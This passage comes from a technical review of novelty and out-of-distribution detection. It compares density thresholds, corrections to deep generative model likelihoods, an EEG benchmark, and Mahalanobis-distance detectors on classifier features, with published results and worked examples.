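In another example, Le Lan and Dinh generate an image with many nearly black pixels, a few white ones and hardly any of a particular dark grey. The white pixels look anomalous, but their density is about 0.001, the same as for the black pixels, because they all have almost the same colour and their small share of the probability is concentrated in a tiny volume. Only the dark grey pixels have a lower density, 0.0001, so a threshold would flag those.

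Zhang and colleagues reply that an input the normal process can't produce has a density of zero, and no change of scale can raise it. A threshold on the true density may therefore still work for photographs. This doesn't help much with classical uses, where normal and novel inputs usually overlap. For example, a stable patient can have a heart rate of 130, and an undamaged bearing can occasionally reach 67 °C.

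In classical uses, only some changes of scale affect how a density model ranks inputs. Converting degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, or standardising each vital sign, multiplies all densities by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Taking logarithms, ratios or squares can change the ranking, because the factor then varies from input to input. The ratio of the normal density to the density of novel inputs stays the same under any reversible change, because both densities are multiplied by the same factor at each input. A plain density threshold relies instead on Bishop's assumption that novel inputs are evenly spread, which depends on the scale.

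The assumption that novel inputs are spread evenly over the possible values is rough but sensible for bearing temperatures, since many faults do push a bearing outside its usual range. For images, evenly spread pixel values look like television static. The CIFAR-10 model scored such noise at 15.77 bits per dimension, against 3.46 for photographs, where a higher score means lower probability. A density threshold therefore works very well on the novel inputs it is designed for, but images of house numbers look nothing like static.

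### Why the reversal is rare in tables of measurements

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested whether tabular data has the same problem. They used all 47 tabular datasets in the ADBench benchmark, most of which have fewer than 100 measurements per input. For each dataset, they fitted a simple flow to half of the normal examples and used its likelihood to separate the other half from the anomalies. They compared the results with those of 13 other detectors.

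The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.86, and the runner-up had 0.84. The flow was among the top two detectors on 40% of the datasets and ranked ninth or lower on only 6%. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it was 0.47. Eight other detectors also fell below 0.5 there, so the anomalies in that dataset are hard for any of these methods to find.

Kim and colleagues go further and conclude that the reversal did not occur on any of the 47 datasets. This conclusion depends on their definition, which counts a low AUROC as a reversal only if most other detectors do better and each of those leads by a wide margin. Their main analysis required a margin of at least 0.3, but no detector beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset, so no dataset could have qualified. Requiring much smaller margins gave the same result, partly because a single detector that is only slightly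 better than the flow rules out a reversal. A simple count is easier to interpret. The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on one of the 47 datasets, which is still a striking contrast with images.

The study attributes the contrast partly to the number of dimensions. If the novel data have lower entropy by a fixed amount per dimension, the total difference grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, as in the Gaussian example with 10% less variance. To test this, the researchers compressed images into fewer components before fitting a flow. This weakened the reversal but did not remove it. With faces as the normal data and house numbers as the novel data, the AUROC rose from 0.12 with 1,024 components to 0.47 with 30. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.31.

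Another proposed explanation is correlation between pixels. It is so strong that, by one estimate, CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 11 independent ways, or 0.4% of their 3,072 dimensions. For four tabular datasets, the share is between 39% and 81%. But a low share is not enough to make a model rate novel inputs as more probable than normal ones. Features that a pretrained network computes from CIFAR-10 vary in about 23 independent ways, or 4% of their 512 dimensions, and the flow still detected novel inputs well using them, with an AUROC of 0.95.

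These results support the classical use of density thresholds on a moderate number of different measurements, where novel inputs seldom score as more normal than normal ones. They are weaker evidence about Gaussian mixtures and kernel estimates, which were not tested. The most similar detector tested, a Gaussian mixture fitted to the codes of an autoencoder, had an average AUROC of only 0.65. Kim and colleagues also chose each detector's settings by its average AUROC on the same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies that a designer would not normally have.

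An average AUROC of 0.86 is also modest for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. If the scores of normal and novel inputs followed Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a monitor with this AUROC would detect about 21% of novel inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Some tables of measurements resemble images more than vital signs. Genetic data, for example, can have tens of thousands of strongly related measurements, but Kim and colleagues excluded it. The widest dataset they tested, a collection of internet advertisements with 1,555 features, gave an AUROC of 0.87 with all its features. Compressing it to 500 components lowered the AUROC to 0.82, and then dropping another tenth of the components raised it to 0.86. That last step slightly lowered the AUROC of a rival detector.

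## Can the likelihood of a deep generative model be corrected?

Researchers have proposed many corrections for the reversal, in which a model fitted to photographs gives images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs. Most keep the trained model and compute a different score from it. Several raise the AUROC for house numbers from about 0.1 to above 0.9. But a correction that works for house numbers can ruin the detection of other novel images, because each correction makes its own assumption about how novel inputs differ from normal ones.

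### Flagging scores that are too low as well as too high

If house numbers get unusually low novelty scores, a system can flag low scores too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed such a test for a batch of M inputs. Their typicality test flags the batch when

|(1/M) Σ z(x_m) − H| > ε

H is the entropy of the model, which they estimate as the average novelty score of the training data. They set ε from normal data alone, by drawing many random batches from a held-out set, computing the left-hand side for each and taking the 99th percentile.

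In the earlier example, the normal data follow a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, and the novel data have 10% less variance. Novel scores are on average 154 lower than normal scores, which have a standard deviation of 39. An upper limit on the score flags almost no novel inputs, but a two-sided test, which also flags low scores, catches 93% of them individually at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the variance is only 2% lower, the two-sided test flags 3% of single inputs but 91% of batches of 25, because normal scores vary less when averaged over a batch.

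With Glow fitted to CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of images of house numbers and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. Batches help only if all their inputs come from the same source, and a monitor usually has to judge one input at a time. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) applied the test to single images with a newer type of flow. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.79, compared with about 0.1 for the raw likelihood.

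The test misses novel inputs whose scores are close to the normal average. When Nalisnick and colleagues fitted Glow to celebrity faces, the average score of CIFAR photographs was closer to H than that of new faces, so no value of ε could separate them. The test also flags normal images that are simple. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, the images it rated most novel were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds.

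The test also misses the pump's stuck temperature sensor. A reading of exactly 60 °C gets the lowest possible score, 1.61, which is only 0.5 below the average of 2.11. To be flagged, it would have to differ from the average by more than ε, which is 2.8 for a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Comparing the density with a second model

Bishop's rule compares p(x) with a constant density for novel inputs. Ratio methods replace the constant with a second density, p₀(x), and use the score

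log p₀(x) − log p(x) = z(x) − z₀(x)

where z₀ is the novelty score under the second model. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this would be the best possible score if p₀ were the true density of novel inputs. The designer no longer has to assume that novel inputs are evenly spread, but has to assume that they resemble p₀ instead.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an image as a background plus an object and assume that the two are independent. They train p₀ on normal images after replacing randomly chosen pixels, usually 10% to 20% of them, with other values. This destroys the details of the object but preserves general statistics, such as how much of the picture is black. If both models fit the background equally well, it cancels out and only the object affects the score.

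The background mattered a great deal in the clothing pictures, where the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. Using the likelihood ratio instead of the likelihood raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.09 to 0.99. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.10 to 0.93.

They also tested the ratio on a more realistic problem, with DNA from ten known classes of bacteria as the normal data and DNA from 60 classes discovered after 2016 as the novel data. The raw likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. The ratio reduced this dependence, but the AUROC rose only from 0.63 to 0.76.

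Novel examples influenced all these results. Ren and colleagues chose the share of pixels or DNA letters to replace, and how strongly to penalize the network's weights, by testing on other novel data: pictures of letters, grey versions of CIFAR-10, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They did not reuse these data in the final tests, but a designer with only normal data could not have made the same choices. For that case, they suggest simulating novel data. They report AUROCs and set no threshold.

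The likelihood ratio is likely to miss novelties in the background itself. If a dirty lens slightly blurs every picture, both models will assign the pictures higher likelihoods, and much of the increase will cancel in the ratio.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use an ordinary image compressor as the second model. Their score is

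S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image, and both terms are in bits per dimension. A compressor that gives some images short files must give others long ones, much as a density that is high in one place must be low elsewhere. A file of b bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−b).

For models fitted to CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across many image collections was stronger than −0.9. Subtracting the size removes most of this dependence. If a compressor needs 5 bits per dimension for a photograph and 3 for a house number, then with Glow's average scores of 3.46 and 2.39, S is −1.54 for the photograph and −0.61 for the house number. The house number now looks more novel.

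With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.08 to 0.95 and for traffic signs from 0.61 to 0.93. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other kinds of object, it rose from 0.58 to 0.74. These values are somewhat inflated because Serrà and colleagues compared the novel images with the training images. Even new CIFAR-10 images tended to score higher than the training images, with an AUROC of 0.62.

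The score needs no novel examples. Serrà and colleagues suggest ranking inputs by score, flagging those with S above zero, setting the threshold at a percentile of the training scores, or tuning it on known novel inputs. They used none of these methods in their tests. The percentile threshold would cause too many false alarms, as thresholds based on training scores usually do.

Correcting the likelihood with a general-purpose compressor implicitly assumes that the compressor handles novel inputs relatively well compared with the trained model. This holds for house numbers but not for photographs of unfamiliar objects, which compress about as badly as photographs of familiar ones. With PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 only from 0.526 to 0.535.

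The choice of model and compressor can matter even more. Bomatter and colleagues found that the correction lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 0.18 to 0.08 when celebrity faces were the normal data. Kim and Yoon obtained 0.80 for the same pair with a different flow. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and proposes another ratio to correct for it.

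### How much could the model improve on this one input?

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that earlier corrections often worked poorly on VAEs. One likely reason is that a VAE's likelihoods differ less between datasets. The likelihoods of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs differed by 1.4 bits per dimension under Glow but only 0.5 under a VAE.

For each image, a VAE's encoder proposes a Gaussian distribution of codes, and its decoder turns codes back into images. Xiao and colleagues keep the decoder fixed and search for the code distribution that suits the new image best. The score is the resulting improvement:

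regret(x) = L(x, best code distribution) − L(x, encoder's code distribution)

where L is the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood. The encoder has practised on normal images, so its proposal for another normal image should be hard to improve. Adjusting the whole network instead would not work, because it could fit almost any single image very well.

Regret raised the AUROC from 0.17 to 0.999 for distinguishing digits from clothing, and from 0.16 to 0.88 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. It can be calculated without novel examples, and Xiao and colleagues leave the threshold to the application. But the method requires a separate optimisation for every input, which is a burden for a continuous monitor. It would also miss a novel image if the encoder happened to produce a good code for it, and might miss one so strange that no code raises its likelihood much.

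### Fitting simple densities to the model's statistics

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, go back to classical density models but apply them to the output of the deep model. They compute several statistics T_j(x) for each normal image and fit a simple density q_j to each one. With kernel density estimates, the score of a new input is

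−Σ_j log q_j(T_j(x))

For a flow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the Gaussian term and the volume term. The method resembles the Oxford researchers' use of the distribution of density values, except that it flags both unusually high and unusually low values. It can also catch an image whose total likelihood is ordinary but whose two parts are not. It needs no examples of novel inputs, and a designer could set the threshold by counting scores on calibration data.

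Adding the scores treats the statistics as independent, although the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. The method also can't detect a novel input whose statistics are all ordinary.

Kim and Yoon compared several corrections on the same flow. Their version of the last approach fits a Gaussian mixture to several statistics together.

| AUROC (normal → novel) | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CelebA → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | CelebA → CIFAR-10 | MNIST → FashionMNIST |
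|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Typicality, single images | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Ratio to a second model | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Compressed size | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Mixture of statistics | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

Every correction greatly improved the detection of house numbers (SVHN) when the normal data were photographs (CIFAR-10), but each did worse than the raw likelihood on at least one other pair of datasets. The ratio and the compressed size failed on clothing when the normal data were digits, where the raw likelihood was almost perfect. A designer who doesn't know which novelties to expect can't tell from normal data which correction to choose. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are the standard test for new corrections, so researchers have developed many of them with house numbers in mind.

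### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon's own correction builds on their finding that slight noise makes house numbers easy to detect. A deployed system can't add noise only to novel images, since it doesn't know which ones they are. Instead, it adds more noise to images that look less familiar. The standard deviation of the noise is

0.4 × (1 − λ)

where λ is the highest cosine similarity between the features of the new image and those of any stored normal image. The features come from a network trained on ImageNet. The flow then scores the noisy image.

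The AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 on all ten pairs Kim and Yoon tested, but this is weak evidence for the flow because the similarity λ alone did about as well, without any density model. The flow also did about as well when they gave it pure noise of the chosen strength, without the image. In these tests, detection depended almost entirely on the pretrained features, and the flow mainly measured how much noise the system had added.

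To test whether the flow can contribute anything, Kim and Yoon replaced λ with random values that separated normal and novel images only moderately well (AUROC 0.76). Adding the flow raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. But the normal data in this test were house numbers, for which the flow's raw likelihood already had an AUROC above 0.99. Combining the flow with the random values therefore detected novel images much less well than the flow's uncorrected likelihood did.

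They used the same noise strength for all the main comparisons rather than tuning it for each pair. The method still relies on more than normal data, because the ImageNet network was trained on photographs of many other things.

### Estimating the density of features instead of pixels

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether the problem comes from using pixels rather than from density estimation itself. They fitted a diffusion model to the features that an image classifier computes. They proved that density gives the highest possible AUROC if novel inputs are uniformly distributed, as Bishop assumed, so a representation that spreads novel inputs more evenly might help.

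Using features did help detect house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.93 when CIFAR-10 was the normal data. The next table gives results for groups of novel datasets, first those similar to the normal data and then those that differ more. It compares the method with six leading detectors that use the same classifier.

| Normal data | Diffusion density | Simple Gaussian | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
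| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.94 |

The comparison slightly favours the rivals, because the best one differs from column to column and a designer could not know in advance which to pick. Even so, the diffusion density performed close to chance on the harder ImageNet-200 novelties, and a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features did better. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes.

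They trained the density models without novel data. Another of their scores, which measures how well the diffusion model predicts added noise, reached 0.81 and 0.86 on ImageNet-200. But novel images influenced this score, because they chose its noise level partly on the evidence that the density scores had separated novel images better at high noise levels.

### Testing whether the latent numbers look like noise

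Instead of the likelihood, Bomatter and colleagues use the numbers that the flow computes from an image. If the flow is accurate, it should turn a normal image into 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, which is enough for a statistical test on a single image.

Their method, called Signal in the Noise, runs two tests. The Anderson–Darling test measures how far the distribution of the numbers departs from a Gaussian. The other test looks for repeating patterns by computing the strength of each frequency and dividing the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. For pure noise, the result is about 1, and regular patterns raise it. The method ranks both results against those of held-out normal images and uses the higher rank as the score:

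score = max(rank of Anderson–Darling result, rank of frequency result)

Calibrating a threshold on this score for a chosen false-alarm rate requires only normal data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC was 0.95 for detecting house numbers but only 0.67 for faces. With faces as the normal data, it was 0.99 for house numbers and 0.91 for CIFAR-10.

They also tested 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, snow and heavy compression. The new method's average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the raw likelihood. It was weakest on changes of contrast, at 0.60, where typicality and density of states both did better.

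Large patches of plain background cause false alarms in normal images, because the flow leaves the patches visible in the latent numbers. The method can also miss a novel image that the flow turns into ordinary-looking noise. Zhang and colleagues' proof that no single-input score can detect every novel distribution also applies to this method.

### A benchmark on brain recordings

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) compared these scores on EEGs, which Roberts and Tarassenko had also used to test their growing mixture. They used two hospital collections, one with over 2,300 people and the other with 1,122. For each collection, they trained a flow on unlabelled two-second windows and a classifier with doctors' assessments as labels. The normal data included both healthy and ill people.

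They then altered the test recordings in ways that faulty equipment or software might. The table shows AUROCs for some of these changes in the larger collection.

| Change to the recording | Classifier confidence | Raw likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Two of 19 channels swapped | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
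| All channels shuffled | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Voltages measured against one electrode | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Activity below 8 Hz filtered out | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Activity above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Signal in the Noise had the highest AUROC under all 15 conditions in this collection. In the other collection, it had the highest under eight conditions, and density of states had the highest under six, including all three changes of the reference electrodes. The energy score, which combines the classifier's class scores before softmax turns them into confidences, had the highest under the remaining condition, a mild filter on slow activity. Apart from that result, the four scores based on the classifier's outputs were mostly close to guessing.

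The raw likelihood failed when a change made the signal smoother, as it also does with images. Typicality and density of states largely corrected this when the smoothing was strong. With shuffled channels, the raw likelihood did better than either method. Shuffling raised the novelty scores, and a two-sided test detects fewer high scores because it allots part of its allowed false alarms to low ones.

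Bomatter and Gouk also tested a threshold fixed in advance, calibrating Signal in the Noise on held-out normal data for a 1% false-alarm rate. They then mixed equal numbers of unaltered windows and windows with a doubled sampling rate. The detector flagged over 99% of the altered windows and 1.5% of the unaltered ones, which at two seconds per window is 27 false alarms an hour. The classifier's accuracy was 67.5% on the whole mixture and 80.7% on the windows that the detector accepted.

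Rejecting windows with low classifier confidence gave only 69.3% accuracy on the mixture. But on unaltered windows, it raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, while Signal in the Noise hardly changed accuracy. Confidence helped identify familiar but difficult cases. Using both methods gave 84.1% accuracy with or without the altered windows.

Bomatter and Gouk helped develop the winning method. The altered recordings don't include new illnesses or unfamiliar patients. The classifier-based scores may also have performed worse because their settings came from work on images. Bomatter and Gouk didn't tune those settings, because tuning would have required novel examples.

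In a smaller experiment that did involve unfamiliar people, nine participants imagined moving their left or right hand, and the researchers trained the models on one of them. Only Signal in the Noise clearly separated this participant's new recordings from those of the other eight. The classifier was considerably less accurate for six of those eight than for the participant it was trained on, but more accurate for the other two. Flagging all eight would have prevented many errors but also withheld the classifier's most accurate predictions.

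## Do Gaussians fitted to a classifier's features detect novel inputs better?

Gaussians fitted to the features of a trained image classifier detect many novel images that a density model of pixels misses. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, a well-tuned feature detector reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on images of house numbers, which pixel densities usually miss. The advantage shrinks when the novel images resemble the classes the network was trained on. The network learned its features to tell those classes apart, so the features may not capture what separates those classes from everything else.

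### One Gaussian per class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a finished classifier and leave it unchanged. Let h(x) be the features that the network computes just before its class scores. The basic method works as follows:

1. Run the labelled training images through the network and record their features.
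2. Compute the mean μ_c of the features for each class c.
3. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix C from all these differences.
4. For a new input, use C to compute the Mahalanobis distance D_c(x) from its features to each class mean, and take the smallest squared distance as the novelty score:

score(x) = min_c D_c(x)²

5. Flag the input if the score is above the threshold κ.

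This is essentially a Gaussian mixture with one component per class, scored using only the nearest component, as in Roberts's method. Expectation-maximisation is unnecessary because the labels already identify each example's component. Sharing one covariance matrix across classes greatly reduces the data needed, because a covariance matrix for 1,024 features has about 525,000 separate entries and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class.

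Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by a link to the softmax function. If the features of class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and the shared covariance, their log density is

−½ hᵀC⁻¹h + μ_cᵀC⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c + constant

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when comparing classes. The rest is linear in h, like the class scores in a softmax classifier. This suggests that the features of each class are Gaussian but doesn't prove it, because other distributions also lead to linear scores. But Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the original classifier.

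The distance can add information that softmax confidence lacks, because the distance includes the cancelled term, which grows as the features move away from all the classes at once.

### How the original detector learned from novel images

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a threshold that flags 5% of it, the basic method detected 55% of house numbers, compared with 32% for softmax confidence. Researchers often report the complement of this detection rate, FPR95, which is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. The basic method's FPR95 was 45%. "Positive" here means accepted as normal, so a "false positive" is a missed novel input rather than a false alarm.

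Lee and colleagues made two additions. One changes each pixel slightly to bring the features closer to the nearest class, then measures the distance again. This separated normal and novel images more clearly in their tests. The other computes a distance at several layers of the network and adds them up with a different weight for each layer. With both, the detection rate rose to 96% and the AUROC to 0.99.

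But the researchers had to choose the size of the pixel change and the weights, and they did so using 1,000 images from each pair of normal and novel collections, so the detector for house numbers had learned from other house numbers. Choosing them this way gives up the advantage of needing only normal data.

Another version of the method doesn't need novel examples. It replaces the novel images with adversarial ones, which are normal images with small changes calculated to mislead the classifier. With this version, the detection rate for house numbers fell from 96% to 76%. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it fell from 92% to 42%, which was still higher than the 20% for softmax confidence.

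### Other scores from the same network

The simplest rival is one minus the largest softmax confidence, which is high when no class stands out. The energy score uses the same class scores f_k(x) but keeps their overall level:

energy(x) = −log Σ_k e^f_k(x)

Suppose one image gets class scores of 10, 4 and 4, and another gets 5, −1 and −1. The softmax confidence is 99.5% for both, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. The energy is −10.0 for the first image and −5.0 for the second, so the second looks more novel. However, the usual training loss also depends only on the differences, so it doesn't directly require normal images to have high scores overall.

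The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new input's features to the k-th closest feature vector among the stored training images. The method usually rescales all feature vectors to length one first. Like a kernel density estimate, it adapts to clusters of any shape but requires storing the training data.

| Score | High when | Needs besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no class stands out | nothing |
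| Energy | all class scores are low | nothing |
| Nearest neighbour | few training images have similar features | features of the training images, and a choice of k |
| Mahalanobis | the features are far from every class mean | class labels, to compute the means and covariance |

For a million training images with 1,024 features each, the nearest-neighbour score has to store about 4 gigabytes, while the means and covariance for 1,000 classes take about 8 megabytes. None of the four scores needs outlier examples, but researchers often use some to choose the settings.

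### Features that all classes share

The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, including many that don't help distinguish novel inputs from normal ones. Suppose a network has 512 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and novel inputs lie five standard deviations from the class mean in just one of them. A detector using that feature alone would have an AUROC above 0.999. But over all 512 features, the squared distance of a normal input has a standard deviation of 32, and the novelty raises it by only 25 on average, so the AUROC falls to about 0.7.

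Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100. Images from CIFAR-10 differed from normal ones mainly in the 120 directions with the most variance, and the remaining directions drowned out the difference. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance:

score(x) = min_c [D_c(x)² − D₀(x)²]

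D₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, regardless of class. Directions in which every class has the same mean contribute equally to both distances, so subtracting D₀ cancels them. Subtracting it removes little of the contribution from directions that separate the classes, because the single Gaussian has a larger variance along them.

The relative distance applies the ratio method from generative models to features, with the overall Gaussian as the second density. It no longer assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly through feature space, but it doesn't correct a failure of the Gaussian assumption. In one of Ren and colleagues' simulations, the data were exactly Gaussian with a shared covariance, and the ordinary distance still had an AUROC of only 0.83, compared with 1.00 for the relative distance.

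On real data, the relative distance raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images from 0.75 to 0.81, barely above the 0.80 of softmax confidence. For DNA from newly discovered bacteria, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.69, but a ratio of two generative models had reached 0.76 in earlier work. A large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) first trained on a much larger image collection did not need the relative distance. After further training on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.94 with the ordinary distance and 0.93 with the relative distance.

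### Features of very different lengths

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the features of some ImageNet classifiers badly violate both assumptions.

If the features of a class followed a Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions, the lengths of the feature vectors would hardly vary, for the same reason that nearly all samples of such a Gaussian lie in a thin shell. In SwinV2-B, a strong classifier, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. The features also had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and some classes were much more spread out than others.

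These violations matter because short feature vectors got low novelty scores whether the image was normal or novel. An image of a single flat colour activates the network only weakly, so its feature vector tends to be short. The squared distance of a normal input from its own class mean averages about 1,024, the number of features. If the squared distance from the all-zero vector to some class mean is smaller than that, an image that activates no features gets a lower novelty score than a typical normal photograph. Density models fitted to pixels similarly give flat grey images low novelty scores.

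The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. For SwinV2-B, this brought the features closer to a Gaussian and halved a measure of how much the classes' variances differ from the shared variance. FPR95 fell from 58% to 31% on NINCO, a collection of novel images whose makers removed pictures of ImageNet classes. The ordinary distance failed on 10 of 17 kinds of simple artificial image, accepting at least a tenth of each kind as normal, while the normalised distance failed on none.

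Müller and Hein tested 44 classifiers on five collections of novel images. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the classifiers. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a recipe that already gave well-behaved features. For one of them, normalisation raised FPR95 on NINCO from 31% to 36%. Normalisation removes the lengths of the feature vectors, along with any useful information in them.

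### Distances to the other classes

A Gaussian mixture with well-separated components depends almost entirely on the nearest one. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the distances to the other classes as well. Their novelty score is

score(x) = min_c D_c(x)² − λ × variance over c of D_c(x)²

where D_c is the normalised distance and λ is a weight that the designer chooses.

The idea comes from neural collapse. Late in a classifier's training, the features of each class tend to contract towards their mean, and the means tend to spread out until they are equally far apart. A normal input is then close to one mean and about equally far from all the others, which gives a high variance. A novel input is often not clearly closest to any one mean.

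Suppose there are ten classes, and a normal image has a squared distance of 5 from one class mean and 15 from each of the others. A novel image also has a squared distance of 5 from one mean, but only 10 from each of the others. The nearest distance can't separate the two images, but the variances of their squared distances are 9 and 2.25. With λ = 0.1, the normal image scores 4.1 and the novel image scores 4.8.

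This adds information about how the classes are arranged, which a density model doesn't use, but it doesn't repair either Gaussian assumption. Averaged over three ImageNet classifiers, the extra term raised the AUROC modestly, from 0.877 to 0.886. It helped least in a network with only 768 features, because 1,000 class means can't all be equally far apart in fewer than 999 dimensions. On its own, the variance had an AUROC of only 0.60.

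Kim and Yoon chose λ using novel images from the OpenImage-O collection. The final test includes other images from that collection, so it is slightly easier than a deployment in which the designer has no novel examples.

### Results for similar and dissimilar novelties

Most recent work uses OpenOOD, a set of benchmarks that divides novel images into "near" ones, which resemble the known classes, and "far" ones, which don't. When ImageNet is the normal data, the near collections are NINCO and SSB-hard, and the far ones are nature photographs, close-ups of textures and OpenImage-O. The table averages Kim and Yoon's results over the collections in each group and over three networks.

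| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR95 | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.67 | 82% | 0.78 | 62% |
| Softmax | 0.75 | 78% | 0.85 | 58% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.74 | 82% | 0.90 | 50% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.71 | 79% | 0.86 | 52% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.79 | 70% | 0.94 | 32% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised, with variance | 0.80 | 67% | 0.94 | 30% |

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance detected similar novelties no better than softmax confidence did. The repaired versions did clearly better than the simple scores, but with a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, the best one missed two thirds of similar novelties and less than a third of dissimilar ones.

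Smaller networks show the same weakness. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), the ordinary distance had an average AUROC of 0.69 on four pairs of similar collections. Adjusting the covariance matrix during use raised it to 0.80 and lowered FPR95 from 73% to 62%.

The relative distance isn't in the table, but Müller and Hein included it in their comparison of 44 networks. On NINCO, the average FPR95 was 54% for the ordinary distance, 49% for the relative one and 43% for the normalised one. Combining the two fixes gave no further improvement.

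The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. Across the 44 networks, FPR95 for the normalised distance ranged from 18% to 53%. ASH-S, which prunes and rescales the features before computing class scores, was among the best detectors on a ResNet-50 in Kim and Yoon's tests, but its AUROC on a Swin-B network was 0.23, much worse than guessing.

Some of the apparent misses may be correct decisions, because most of OpenOOD's novel collections contain some pictures of known classes. This doesn't explain the high FPR95 on NINCO, whose makers removed such pictures.

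### What a deployed detector would still need

Unlike the AUROC, FPR95 uses a threshold, which is set from normal data alone. The two measures can rank scores differently. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had a higher AUROC than the energy score (0.92 against 0.90) but a worse FPR95 (46% against 40%).

A false-alarm rate of 5% is too high for most monitors. If one image in a thousand contained a similar novelty, only about one alarm in 150 would be real, even with the best score in the table.

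Benchmarks rarely report detection at stricter thresholds, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the scores of normal and novel images follow Gaussians with equal spread. Under this assumption, an FPR95 of 67% would imply an AUROC of 0.80, which is the measured value. The figures for dissimilar novelties also fit this assumption. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the best score would then detect only about 3% of similar novelties and 18% of dissimilar ones.

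The designer also needs enough calibration images from the place where the system will operate. False-alarm rates can differ between classes, as they can between a machine's operating modes, and the overall rate doesn't show this. At the 95% threshold, the ordinary distance with SwinV2-B flagged normal images from only 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with 728 for the normalised distance. FPR95 doesn't predict what share of novel inputs the system will miss unless those inputs resemble the ones in the benchmark.

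### Does distance in feature space measure novelty?

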